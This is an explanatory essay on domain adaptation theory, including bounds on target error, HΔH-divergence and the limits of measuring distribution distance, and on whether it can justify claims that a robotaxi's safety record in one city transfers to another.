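# Domain adaptation theory as a basis for claims that two operating areas are similar

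## What it means to say that two operating areas are similar

Domain adaptation theory is the branch of machine learning theory that studies decision rules developed in one setting and used in another. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of a spam filter that a company trains on its present users' email and then gives to a new user, whose email looks different. The theory puts an upper limit on how often the filter will be wrong for the new user. This limit is the sum of the filter's error rate on the old email, a distance between the two kinds of email, and the combined error rate of the best single filter for both.

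Operators of automated vehicles have a problem of the same form. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, including 92.1 million in Phoenix and 8.6 million in Atlanta, according to its safety dashboard. By November 2026 it was operating in 15 American cities, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026), and it had little record of its own in the newest of them. A company that has driven many safe miles in one city and wants to open in another will want to use those miles as some evidence of safety in the new city, on the ground that the two cities are alike.

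A *similarity claim* is the claim that a new area (the target area) is enough like an old one (the source area) for safety evidence from the old one to apply to the new one. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), a company post about five new cities, comes close to making this claim explicitly. Waymo compares its driving in each new city with "a proven baseline" and looks for local peculiarities, which it describes as "becoming fewer with every city". The post gives no figure for how much a city can differ before the baseline stops applying.

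It is reasonable to want to reuse evidence. *ODD Change Management*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, gives the example of a company that has assured a system for Japan at great expense and wants to bring it to Europe without starting again. But *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) finds that assessors often either reuse all the old evidence or discard all of it.

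### The operational design domain

The industry's descriptions of an area start from the *operational design domain*, or ODD. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) quotes the common definition in full from J3016, a standard of the engineers' society SAE. The ODD is the set of operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function", including limits of weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. The ODD also sets the scope of the safety argument, because the maker has to show that the system is safe inside it and will not stray outside.

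The J3016 definition does not list the conditions. *Road Vehicles* (International Organization for Standardization, 2023), better known as ISO 34503, arranges operating conditions in a hierarchy of attributes. The top level consists of scenery elements (whatever stays in place, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights), environmental conditions (weather, illumination, airborne particles and connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Each has further subdivisions. For example, scenery includes the drivable area, whose type may be a motorway, a local road or a parking space.

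If a maker lists an attribute without dividing it, the entry includes all of the attribute's subcategories. A system that can handle only light rain, which ISO 34503 defines as less than 2.5 mm an hour, therefore needs an entry for light rain, because "rainfall" alone would include a downpour. Attributes can also depend on one another. For example, a system might be limited to 70 km/h in dry conditions and 40 km/h in rain.

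ISO 34503 also separates the ODD, which is a specification of the system, from the *target operational domain*, which describes the place where the system will run. That place may contain conditions the system wasn't designed for, or may become closed to the system for other reasons. In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's taxis from the state's freeways, and Waymo then paused all its freeway driving, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). This removed one value of one attribute, the motorway, from the area where the service runs.

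These descriptions specify which driving conditions are included but not how often they occur, which matters a great deal for similarity. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, defines the ODD mathematically as a subset of all possible combinations of attribute values. The example is a system for motorways with no pedestrians present, at up to 60 km/h. Any moment of driving falls either inside or outside that set, regardless of how common it is.

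### Three meanings of "similar"

Calling two cities similar may mean that they have the same attributes, so the operator ticks the same boxes on the ISO list for both. It may also mean that the same situations occur equally often in both, or that the same system has, or would have, the same accident rate in both. People easily switch between these meanings, but the first doesn't guarantee the second, and the second doesn't guarantee the third.

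Two operating areas can have the same attributes and still have different accident rates, because the attributes can occur with different frequencies. Suppose City A and City B both have streets with a limit of 50 km/h, junctions with signals, light rain, night driving, pedestrians and cyclists, but 5% of the situations that a car meets in City A are wet, compared with 30% in City B. If the car has one accident per million dry situations and ten per million wet ones, its overall rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 accidents per million situations in City A. In City B it is 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 10 = 3.70, more than two and a half times as high.

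City C has the same list as City A, with the same frequencies, including 5% wet. But drivers in City C often run the first second of a red light, so a car that moves off promptly on green gets hit more often. Suppose the car's accident rate in dry situations is three per million instead of one, and the wet rate is unchanged. The overall rate is then 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 10 = 3.35 per million, against 1.45 in City A, even though the frequencies are the same.

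If "drivers run red lights" were added to the list of attributes, City C's frequencies would no longer match the other city's. An accident rate is the sum, over all situations, of how often each situation occurs times the chance of an accident in it. In principle, then, if the list captured everything that affects the chance of an accident, equal frequencies would mean equal rates for the same car. But no list is that complete. Abrecht and colleagues argue that it is practically impossible to determine all the relevant properties of the world, and that any written ODD is a coarse approximation. A claim that two areas have "the same situations with the same frequency" therefore covers only the situations that somebody thought to list.

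Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider an automated vehicle that drives the same road network in winter and summer but meets rain, darkness, glare and dense traffic in different proportions. They conclude that an operating area must be modelled as a probability distribution over scenarios, because a set of scenarios leaves out how often each one occurs. In their numerical illustration, adverse scenarios make up 14% of the total in winter and 9% in summer.

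Evidence from real cities is harder to interpret than invented examples. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, trained a small neural network to score how alike cities are, using road maps, census data and records of fatal crashes. Phoenix and Austin scored 0.91, where 1 means identical. Jang also estimated that Waymo's cars had 2.90 crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 10.15 in Austin between June 2025 and April 2026, counting those the company reported to the federal regulator.

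The true gap is probably much smaller. Jang had no mileage by city for those months, and instead divided an estimated total according to each city's share of all the miles Waymo had driven through December 2025. This gives too few miles to Austin, where the fleet was growing fast, and too many to Phoenix. Combined with Waymo's dashboard totals for June 2026, Jang's shares imply that Austin supplied about 11% of the miles that the study's four cities added in the first half of 2026, rather than the 6% Jang assumed, and that Phoenix supplied about 26% rather than 40%. With those shares, the rates would be about 5.7 in Austin and 4.5 in Phoenix. Austin had only 74 crashes, so a gap of that size could be chance. The accident rate is therefore hard to measure precisely in a city with few miles, even though it sounds like the easiest of the three meanings to check.

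A claim that two operating areas are similar needs to specify a unit of measurement. On Waymo's dashboard, crashes with any reported injury are 72% below a benchmark for human drivers in Phoenix, 90% below in San Francisco and 62% below in Los Angeles. Each percentage is relative to local human drivers, so two cities could have the same percentage but quite different numbers of injury crashes per mile.

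The operator needs to know the accident rate in a new city before it opens there, but it cannot yet observe that rate. It can check the attributes from maps and an inspection, and estimate some of the frequencies from weather records, traffic counts and a few weeks of test driving. A similarity claim is an inference from these attributes and frequencies to the accident rate, and that inference needs a justification.

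### The vocabulary of the theory, applied to driving

Domain adaptation theory has precise terms for this kind of inference, and they are easiest to learn from one small decision. A car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. It measures only the gap, in seconds, before the next oncoming car arrives, and it must choose "go" or "wait".

Ben-David and colleagues define a *domain* as a probability distribution D over inputs paired with a labelling function f that gives the right output for each input. Here D describes how often each length of gap occurs, and f gives whether a gap of that length is long enough. (The function may take a value between 0 and 1 where the right answer is itself uncertain.) The *source* domain (D<sub>S</sub>, f<sub>S</sub>) is the city where the operator has gathered its evidence, and the *target* domain (D<sub>T</sub>, f<sub>T</sub>) is the new city.

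A *hypothesis* h is any rule that turns an input into an output, and a *hypothesis class* H is the set of rules under consideration. For the left turn, H might contain the rule "go if the gap is at least t seconds" for every value of t. For a neural network, H contains a rule for every possible setting of the network's parameters, so H is very large.

The *source error* of h is the probability that h is wrong on an input drawn from the source:

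ε<sub>S</sub>(h) = E<sub>x∼D<sub>S</sub></sub> |h(x) − f<sub>S</sub>(x)|

The *target error* ε<sub>T</sub>(h) is the same quantity for the new city. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a five-second gap is enough in the old city but the new one requires six seconds because oncoming drivers there go faster. The rule "go at five seconds" has a source error of zero. If 8% of the gaps in the new city last between five and six seconds, the rule's target error is 8%.

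An error in this sense is only loosely related to an accident, because a needless wait and a turn into the path of a lorry each count as one error. Abrecht and colleagues point out that machine learning usually gives every example equal weight, whereas safety engineers multiply an event's frequency by its severity. Anyone who uses the theory for a safety claim has to choose an output whose errors are dangerous.

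*Unlabelled data* are recorded situations without a judgement of the right output, such as a log of gap lengths from the new city. *Labelled data* also include that judgement or a record of the outcome. Any car with the right sensors and a human driver can collect unlabelled data, but labelling requires either expert time or waiting for outcomes. The distinction matters because unlabelled data provide information only about D<sub>T</sub>, and learning about f<sub>T</sub> requires labels.

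Two kinds of difference between domains are *covariate shift* and *concept shift*. Under covariate shift, inputs occur with different frequencies in the two domains, but the right output for each input stays the same. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give the example of a survey about overcrowding conducted in a city's main square, which over-represents people from the centre and includes very few from the outskirts. City B, with its extra rain, is close to a pure case. Under concept shift, the right output for the same input differs between the two domains. The gap of five and a half seconds is an example, since the right answer is "go" in the old city and "wait" in the new one. City C is also an example if the correct response to a fresh green light there is to hesitate. Kouw and Loog add that nobody can adapt a rule to concept shift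 without labelled data from the target domain.

A real move to a new operating area changes both the inputs and the right outputs. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) lists road geometry, traffic rules and patterns of interaction among the things that vary from city to city. Different geometry mostly changes which inputs come up, different rules change the right output, and different patterns of interaction can do either. Ben-David and colleagues allow the labelling function to differ between domains, rather than assuming covariate shift, as long as a single rule does well in both.

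The definitions don't specify what counts as an input. Abrecht and colleagues separate the distribution of conditions that people would describe in words, such as weather and road features, from the distribution of sensor data, such as pixels and laser returns. One can change without the other. For example, an ageing camera changes the pixels recorded on a street that has otherwise stayed the same. The distance between two cities' input distributions therefore depends on which kind of input it compares.

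The theory also has a different purpose from a safety claim. Ben-David and colleagues ask when a classifier trained on source data will do well on the target, and how best to mix a little target data into the training. Those questions are for someone still choosing a rule from H, whereas a safety claim concerns a single h, already fixed in a software release. The difference will matter once the bound is stated, because a guarantee that covers every rule in H has to allow for rules that will never be used on the road.

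Can domain adaptation theory support the claim that a new operating area is similar enough to an old one for the old area's safety evidence to apply there? Can it still do so when the distance between the two areas is hard to measure and nobody knows what correct behaviour they share?

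## How the bound on target error works

An operator can count how often its system is wrong in the old city and wants a limit on how often it will be wrong in the new one. Ben-David and colleagues prove two theorems that give such a limit. Theorem 1 holds for any rule, but it depends on a distance between the cities that nobody can estimate reliably. Theorem 2 uses a smaller distance that the operator can estimate from unlabelled data, and it adds a term, λ, that measures how well a single rule can do in both cities.

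### Theorem 1: a limit that uses every difference between the cities

For any rule h, Theorem 1 is:

ε<sub>T</sub>(h) ≤ ε<sub>S</sub>(h) + d<sub>1</sub>(D<sub>S</sub>, D<sub>T</sub>) + min{ E<sub>x∼D<sub>S</sub></sub>|f<sub>S</sub>(x) − f<sub>T</sub>(x)|, E<sub>x∼D<sub>T</sub></sub>|f<sub>S</sub>(x) − f<sub>T</sub>(x)| }

Here ε<sub>S</sub>(h) is the source error, and d<sub>1</sub> is the *L1 distance* between the two distributions of inputs. The L1 distance is twice the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the two cities in the probability of any set of inputs. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no inputs in common. The last term is the average difference between the right outputs in the two cities, taken over whichever city's inputs make it smaller.

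The proof first judges the rule in the old city by the new city's standard of correctness. Here ε<sub>S</sub>(h, g) is the probability that h and another function g differ on an input from the old city, and ε<sub>S</sub>(h) is short for ε<sub>S</sub>(h, f<sub>S</sub>). Changing only the standard, from ε<sub>S</sub>(h, f<sub>S</sub>) to ε<sub>S</sub>(h, f<sub>T</sub>), can raise the error by at most the average difference between f<sub>S</sub> and f<sub>T</sub> on the old city's inputs. Then changing the inputs, from ε<sub>S</sub>(h, f<sub>T</sub>) to ε<sub>T</sub>(h, f<sub>T</sub>), can raise it by at most the L1 distance. (Half the L1 distance would do, since a rule's error on any one input lies between 0 and 1.) Changing the inputs before the standard gives the same bound, except that the difference between f<sub>S</sub> and f<sub>T</sub> is averaged over the new city's inputs, so the theorem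 can use the smaller of the two averages.

One reason Ben-David and colleagues replace the L1 distance is that finite samples can't give an accurate estimate of it for arbitrary distributions. If sensors record gap lengths finely enough, no two recordings are identical, so even two samples from the same city look completely different.

The other reason is that the L1 distance is too strict, because it counts differences that could never affect a decision. If the cars in one city round gap lengths to even hundredths of a second and those in another round to odd hundredths, the two sets of records have no value in common. The L1 distance is then 2, its maximum, even if the traffic is the same. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, also point out that the L1 distance can be large even where a rule should carry over easily.

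### Comparing the cities only where rules disagree

The remedy is to compare the cities only on sets of inputs that rules in H can pick out. For a rule h, let I(h) be the set of inputs to which h gives the output 1, which in the left-turn example means "go". The *H-divergence* is:

d<sub>H</sub>(D<sub>S</sub>, D<sub>T</sub>) = 2 sup<sub>h∈H</sub> |Pr<sub>D<sub>S</sub></sub>[I(h)] − Pr<sub>D<sub>T</sub></sub>[I(h)]|

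where "sup" means the largest value over all the rules in H. For rules of the form "go if the gap is at least t seconds", this amounts to comparing the share of gaps longer than t in each city, for every t, and doubling the biggest difference. The H-divergence is never larger than the L1 distance. Finite samples can also estimate it, provided H has a finite *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible a class of rules is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which H has a rule to match every possible assignment of outputs. For the threshold rules it is 1, because no threshold gives "go" for a shorter gap and "wait" for a longer one.

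An error is a disagreement between a rule and the right answer, however, and rules can disagree on a set that no single rule picks out. Thresholds of five and six seconds disagree about gaps between five and six seconds, but no threshold rule gives "go" for those gaps alone. Ben-David and colleagues therefore define the *symmetric difference class* HΔH, which contains one function for every pair of rules in H, equal to 1 wherever the two rules disagree. The *HΔH-divergence* is:

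d<sub>HΔH</sub>(D<sub>S</sub>, D<sub>T</sub>) = 2 sup<sub>h,h′∈H</sub> |Pr<sub>D<sub>S</sub></sub>[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr<sub>D<sub>T</sub></sub>[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|

In the rounded-gap example, suppose the recorded lengths are spread evenly over ten seconds, with 500 possible values in each city. Any interval contains at most one more value from one city than from the other. Half the HΔH-divergence is therefore 1/500, or 0.2%, whereas half the L1 distance is 100% because the cities share no recorded values.

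*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, gave an earlier version of the bound that used the H-divergence and assumed that both domains have the same labelling function. An example shows why the H-divergence is not enough. Suppose H contains only two rules, "slow down if the road is wet" and "slow down if it is dark". In the old city, half the situations are wet and dark and half are dry and light. In the new city, half are wet and light and half are dry and dark. Each rule slows the car in half the situations in both cities, so the H-divergence is zero.

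But the two rules always agree in the old city and never agree in the new one. If darkness is the right reason to slow down in both cities, the wet-road rule has a source error of zero and a target error of 100%. The earlier bound would limit its target error to zero, plus an allowance for sample size. The HΔH-divergence here is 2, so the later bound correctly allows for an error of 100%. An operator who compares two cities one attribute at a time can make the same mistake as the earlier bound, because each attribute can be equally common in both cities while the combinations differ.

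### The joint error λ

Theorem 2 also needs a measure of how far one rule can be right in both places. Let h∗ be the rule in H with the smallest sum of source error and target error. Ben-David and colleagues call it the *ideal joint hypothesis*, and the *joint error* is that smallest sum:

λ = ε<sub>S</sub>(h∗) + ε<sub>T</sub>(h∗)

If some rule in H is always right in both cities, λ is zero. In the earlier case, the right threshold is five seconds in the old city and six in the new one. Suppose that 8% of the gaps in each city lie between the two. A threshold of five is then wrong 8% of the time in the new city, and a threshold of six is wrong 8% of the time in the old one. A threshold in between splits the 8% between the two cities. The two error rates add up to 8% in every case, so λ is 8%.

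λ also depends on what H contains. If the right answer depends on the oncoming car's speed, and the rules in H use only the length of the gap, even the best threshold will make mistakes. λ is then above zero although both cities have the same right answers. On the other hand, if H contains the labelling functions of both cities, λ is never larger than the last term of Theorem 1, because each of those functions is perfect in its own city and its error in the other city is one of the two averages in that term.

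### Theorem 2 and its proof

Theorem 2 combines these quantities. Take m′ unlabelled inputs from each city, and let d be the VC dimension of H. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of samples, every rule h in H satisfies:

ε<sub>T</sub>(h) ≤ ε<sub>S</sub>(h) + ½ d̂<sub>HΔH</sub> + 4√[(2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′] + λ

The hat on d̂<sub>HΔH</sub> shows that this is the divergence between the two samples, not the true divergence between the cities. The square-root term allows for the difference between these two divergences and shrinks as the samples grow.

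The proof relies on a *triangle inequality* for disagreement: for any three functions, the probability that f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub> differ is at most the probability that f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>3</sub> differ plus the probability that f<sub>2</sub> and f<sub>3</sub> differ. This is true because, wherever f<sub>1</sub> gives "go" and f<sub>2</sub> gives "wait", f<sub>3</sub> has to differ from one of them. The steps are:

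1. **ε<sub>T</sub>(h) ≤ ε<sub>T</sub>(h∗) + ε<sub>T</sub>(h, h∗).** This is the triangle inequality in the new city, with h∗ as the third function. Wherever the car's rule is wrong, either h∗ is wrong too or the two rules disagree.
2. **ε<sub>T</sub>(h, h∗) ≤ ε<sub>S</sub>(h, h∗) + |ε<sub>T</sub>(h, h∗) − ε<sub>S</sub>(h, h∗)|.** This is only arithmetic. It replaces the rate of disagreement in the new city with the rate in the old city plus the gap between the two rates.
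3. **|ε<sub>T</sub>(h, h∗) − ε<sub>S</sub>(h, h∗)| ≤ ½ d<sub>HΔH</sub>(D<sub>S</sub>, D<sub>T</sub>).** The HΔH-divergence is twice the largest such gap for any pair of rules in H, and h and h∗ are one such pair.
4. **ε<sub>S</sub>(h, h∗) ≤ ε<sub>S</sub>(h) + ε<sub>S</sub>(h∗).** This is the triangle inequality again, in the old city, with the right answer f<sub>S</sub> as the third function.
5. **ε<sub>T</sub>(h) ≤ ε<sub>S</sub>(h) + ½ d<sub>HΔH</sub>(D<sub>S</sub>, D<sub>T</sub>) + λ.** Putting the earlier steps together leaves ε<sub>S</sub>(h∗) and ε<sub>T</sub>(h∗), whose sum is λ by definition.
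6. **Replace the true divergence with the sample divergence plus the square-root term.** This step uses a known result on how fast sample estimates approach the true value, along with the fact that the VC dimension of HΔH is at most twice that of H.

Theorem 1 compares the car's rule directly with the new city's right answers, f<sub>T</sub>. Because f<sub>T</sub> is unknown, the car could be wrong on any set of inputs, so the distance has to cover every set. Theorem 2 instead compares the car's rule with h∗, which is also unknown but belongs to H, so the distance only has to cover the disagreements between rules in H. Checking whether two rules disagree takes no labels, so unlabelled data are enough to estimate the distance. The new city's right answers enter the proof only through ε<sub>T</sub>(h∗), which is part of λ.

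### A worked example with one right threshold

Suppose that gaps in the old city are spread evenly between 2 and 12 seconds, so each one-second interval contains 10% of them. In the new, busier city they are spread evenly between 0 and 8 seconds, so each one-second interval contains 12.5%. In both cities the car should go if the gap is at least six seconds, but its software goes if the gap is at least five. H contains every threshold rule. These invented numbers are exact probabilities, so the example needs no allowance for sample size.

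The car is wrong about gaps between five and six seconds, so its source error is 10% and its true target error is 12.5%. The six-second rule is always right in both cities, so λ is zero.

Two threshold rules disagree on an interval of gaps. The cities differ most on the interval from 0 to 8 seconds, which contains all of the new city's gaps and 60% of the old city's. Half the HΔH-divergence is therefore 40%, and Theorem 2 gives a bound of 10% + 40% + 0 = 50%, four times the true target error. Theorem 1 gives 10% + 80% + 0 = 90%, but Theorem 2's bound is lower only because of the factor of two in Theorem 1's proof. No other set of gaps differs more between these two cities, so the total variation distance is also 40%, and considering only disagreements between threshold rules doesn't tighten the bound in this example.

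All the slack in Theorem 2 comes from step 3. The two rules that matter are the car's five-second threshold and the correct six-second one, and their disagreement rates in the two cities differ by only 2.5 percentage points. The proof replaces this with 40 points, the largest difference for any pair of rules in H. Here that pair is a rule that goes at any gap and a rule that waits for an eight-second gap.

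The theorem doesn't require H to contain a rule that goes at any gap, and nobody would put a car with that rule on the road. H must contain the car's own rule and, for λ to be small, a rule that does well in both cities. Suppose H contains only thresholds between four and eight seconds. Two rules in H can then disagree only on gaps in that interval, which holds 40% of the old city's gaps and 50% of the new city's. The bound falls to 10% + 10% + 0 = 20%.

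This improvement depends on knowing something about the new city. If the right threshold there were ten seconds, the theorem would still hold for the narrower H, but λ would no longer be zero. An operator who assumed λ was zero would get a bound that is too low.

### Losses other than right and wrong

The theorems so far count every error equally, and they apply only to yes-or-no outputs. Mansour and colleagues extend the idea to other measures of error with the *discrepancy distance*. Let L be a *loss function*, which assigns a cost to each pair of outputs, and let L<sub>S</sub>(h, h′) and L<sub>T</sub>(h, h′) be the average cost of the difference between h and h′ in the old city and in the new one. The discrepancy distance is the largest difference between these two averages for any pair of rules:

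disc<sub>L</sub>(D<sub>S</sub>, D<sub>T</sub>) = max<sub>h,h′∈H</sub> |L<sub>S</sub>(h′, h) − L<sub>T</sub>(h′, h)|

Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* that the discrepancy distance is half the HΔH-divergence when the loss L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. But the discrepancy distance also covers outputs such as the speed at which to take a bend, where the loss is the car's error in km/h.

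Their bound has a different form from Theorem 2. Let b<sub>S</sub> be the best rule in H for the old city and b<sub>T</sub> the best for the new one. Then:

L<sub>T</sub>(h, f<sub>T</sub>) ≤ L<sub>T</sub>(b<sub>T</sub>, f<sub>T</sub>) + L<sub>S</sub>(h, b<sub>S</sub>) + disc<sub>L</sub>(D<sub>S</sub>, D<sub>T</sub>) + L<sub>S</sub>(b<sub>S</sub>, b<sub>T</sub>)

The bound of Mansour and colleagues is sometimes tighter than Theorem 2. Suppose the two cities have the same distribution of inputs, and the car already uses the best rule in H for both, which is wrong 2% of the time in each. Theorem 2 gives 2% for the source error plus 4% for λ, or 6%. The bound of Mansour and colleagues gives 2%, the true target error, because the car's rule is the best rule for both cities.

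Mansour and colleagues' bound can also be looser than Theorem 2. In one example, H contains only rule A, which the car uses, and rule B. A makes no errors in the old city and is wrong 10% of the time in the new one. B is wrong 10% of the time in the old city and 9% in the new one, so A is the best rule in the old city and B is the best in the new one. For A, Theorem 2 gives 10% plus the distance, while the other bound gives 9% + 0 + 10% = 19% plus the same distance. Mansour and colleagues acknowledge that neither bound is better in general. Theorem 2 suits an operator's records better because it uses the car's error rate in the old city, whereas the other bound uses the car's disagreement with the best possible rule there.

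The extension applies only to losses that are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality. Symmetry means that taking a bend 10 km/h too fast must give the same loss as taking it 10 km/h too slowly. This matters for safety because a loss that weights errors by their severity, as safety engineers do, is usually not symmetric. The triangle inequality rules out squared error, because an error of 20 km/h gives a loss of 400, while two steps of 10 km/h give 100 each, or 200 in total.

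For yes-or-no decisions, we can partly avoid this problem by counting only dangerous errors, where the car goes when it should wait. A one-directional triangle inequality still holds, because whenever the car wrongly goes, h∗ either waits at that gap or wrongly goes too. If the distance is taken over sets where one rule goes and another waits, the proof of Theorem 2 still works, but the joint term becomes the rate at which h∗ makes dangerous errors in the new city plus the rate at which it waits needlessly in the old one. The operator then needs to believe that some single rule is safe in the new city without being overcautious in the old one.

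### A bound for one finished system

Theorem 2 covers every rule in H at once, but a safety claim needs a limit for only one, the released software. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, define a distance that fixes one rule h and lets only the other vary:

d<sub>h,H</sub>(D<sub>S</sub>, D<sub>T</sub>) = sup<sub>h′∈H</sub> (Pr<sub>D<sub>T</sub></sub>[h′(x) ≠ h(x)] − Pr<sub>D<sub>S</sub></sub>[h′(x) ≠ h(x)])

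The *disparity discrepancy* can replace half the HΔH-divergence in step 3 of the proof without any other change, because the car's rule is already known at that point and only h∗ is unknown. It is never larger than half the HΔH-divergence, because it takes the largest value over only the pairs of rules that include the car's. It also drops the absolute value, since only a rise in disagreement from the old city to the new one can raise the bound on target error.

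In the left-turn example, the sets to compare are now the intervals that begin or end at five seconds, the car's own threshold. If H contains all thresholds, the largest rise is in the share of gaps shorter than five seconds, from 30% in the old city to 62.5% in the new one. If H contains only thresholds between four and eight seconds, the largest rise is in the share of gaps between five and eight seconds, from 30% to 37.5%. The true target error is 12.5% in each row.

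| Bound | Rules in H | Source error | Distance | Labelling difference or λ | Limit on target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | any rule | 10% | 80% | 0 | 90% |
| Theorem 2 | all thresholds | 10% | 40% | 0 | 50% |
| One fixed rule | all thresholds | 10% | 32.5% | 0 | 42.5% |
| Theorem 2 | 4 to 8 seconds | 10% | 10% | 0 | 20% |
| One fixed rule | 4 to 8 seconds | 10% | 7.5% | 0 | 17.5% |

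Fixing the car's rule helps here, but much less than removing absurd rules from H, because the unknown rule h∗ can still be any rule in the class, and absurd rules still make the distance large. The fixed-rule distance also applies to only one software release, so an operator who changes the software has to compute it again, whereas the HΔH-divergence stays the same as long as H does.

Zhang and colleagues had training in mind. One reason they give for fixing a rule is that a learning algorithm can search over a single unknown rule more easily than over pairs. Their main bound is for classifiers that score each possible answer and choose the highest. It uses a *margin loss*, which counts an answer as fully right only if its score beats every other by a set amount, and as partly wrong if it wins by less. The bound on the target error consists of the margin loss in the old city, a margin version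 of the distance, and a margin version of λ. An operator who used it would have to count the system's narrowly correct decisions in the old city as partly wrong.

### What follows when the distance is large

All of these bounds limit the error only relative to that of the best rule for both domains. Ben-David and colleagues say that an absolute limit would need a strong assumption about how the two domains are related, which they do not make. One such assumption would be that the right answers in the old city determine those in the new one. The theorems also give no value for λ. Redko and colleagues mark most of the later bounds in their catalogue, including those of Mansour and of Zhang, as containing a term that cannot be estimated.

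This also means that a failure in the new city cannot refute the theorem. If a car that made no errors in the old city is wrong 8% of the time in a new one with the same distribution of gaps, Theorem 2 implies that λ is at least 8%. A small distance is reassuring only if there are independent reasons to believe that λ is small.

A lemma in the 2010 paper implies that the source error and the target error differ by at most ½ d<sub>HΔH</sub> + λ. If the distance and λ are both small, the car can't be much better or much worse in the new city than in the old one.

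A large distance does not mean that the target error is large. Suppose that gaps on the old city's quiet roads all last between 8 and 12 seconds, that gaps in the new city all last less than 4 seconds, and that six seconds is the right threshold in both. The HΔH-divergence is 2, its maximum. A car that accepts gaps of six seconds or more has a source error of zero, and λ is zero, so Theorem 2 limits its target error to 100%. That bound is *vacuous*, meaning true but uninformative. The car's actual target error is zero, because it correctly waits at every gap in the new city.

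A second car, which goes at any gap, also has a source error of zero because going was always right in the old city, but it is wrong every time in the new city. The two cars have the same source error, distance and λ, so any limit that uses only those three numbers has to be 100% for both. A limit calculated for the first car's rule alone would also have to be 100%. Any threshold up to eight seconds fits the old city's evidence, and if the right rule were to go at any gap, the first car would be wrong every time in the new city. An operator who finds a large distance therefore can't use the old city's record to limit the error in the new one, but has no evidence yet that the system will do badly there.

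## Whether the distance between two areas can be measured

Theorem 2 helps an operator only if the operator can estimate the distance between two cities from driving logs. In principle, the operator can do this for the HΔH-divergence but not for the total variation distance. In practice, even the HΔH-divergence is hard to compute, and its value depends on which features of a scene the logs record.

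### Why logs cannot prove that two cities are alike

Suppose an operator has recorded a billion gap lengths in each of two cities, so precisely that no value occurs twice. Gaps in both cities may follow the same smooth distribution, in which case the total variation distance is zero. Or each city may have its own fixed list of 10<sup>24</sup> possible gap lengths, scattered at random over the same range, with no value on both lists. The total variation distance is then 100%. But the chance of drawing any value twice from such a list in a billion attempts is less than one in a million, so the logs would look the same in both cases.

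Hore and Barber (2026), in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, prove a theorem about methods that report an upper limit on the total variation distance between two distributions. If such a method is right at least 95% of the time for every pair of distributions, it must report 100% at least 95% of the time whenever the distributions are continuous, even if they are identical. A method that ignores the data, randomly reporting 100% with 95% probability and 0% otherwise, does just as well. The theorem holds for logs of any size, even if they record only one variable, such as gap length.

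Driving logs can prove that two cities differ, but not that they are alike. If 30% of the gaps in the old city are shorter than five seconds, against 62.5% in the new one, the total variation distance is at least 32.5%, less a small allowance for chance. Hore and Barber also warn against treating an ordinary statistical test that finds no difference as evidence of similarity, because the test may have had too little data.

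An operator could avoid the problem of values that never repeat by sorting scenes into a finite number of categories, such as the combinations of attributes in an ODD. But Hore and Barber cite results showing that a reliable estimate over K categories requires many more than K/log K records from each city. Thirty yes-or-no attributes have about a billion combinations, so K/log K is about 50 million. With sixty attributes, it is about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

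Ranking cities by similarity is easier than measuring the distance between them. *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation* (2019) points out that, given two known distributions and samples from a third, one can tell roughly which of the two is closer to the third even when neither distance can be estimated. An operator that knew exactly how situations were distributed in Phoenix and Atlanta could therefore use samples from a new city to tell roughly which of them it resembled more, without learning whether it closely resembled either.

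Hore and Barber propose a *blurred total variation distance*, which compares records from two cities after adding random noise of the same width to every record. Noise a tenth of a second wide would hide the difference between the two cities that round gap lengths to even and odd hundredths of a second. An operator can compute a valid upper limit on the blurred distance from logs, with no assumptions about the distributions, but the limit becomes less informative when each record has many independent features. The operator also has to choose the width of the noise, and with enough noise any two cities look identical. A small blurred distance is reassuring only about decisions that don't depend on details finer than the noise, and it's far from obvious that a neural network's decisions meet that condition.

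### Why a limited class of rules makes the distance measurable

The H-divergence and the HΔH-divergence compare two cities only on sets of scenes that a limited class of rules can pick out. The idea comes from Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004), *Detecting Change in Data Streams*. To detect changes in a stream of measurements, such as the strengths of metal beams leaving a factory, they measured the largest change in the probability of any set the user cares about.

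This works because there are few sets to compare. A log of ten different gap lengths has 1,024 subsets, but threshold rules can pick out only 11 of them. The sets on which two threshold rules can disagree are intervals, and there are only 56 of these. The share of scenes in any one set is easy to estimate, but when many sets are compared, a few will differ between the two logs by chance. The allowance for this depends on the logarithm of the number of sets, divided by the number of records.

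If a class contains every subset of m records, the natural logarithm of the number of sets, divided by m, is 0.69 however large m is, so the allowance never shrinks. For a class with VC dimension d, the number of sets grows no faster than about m<sup>d</sup>, so the ratio is at most about d·log(m)/m, which falls towards zero as m grows.

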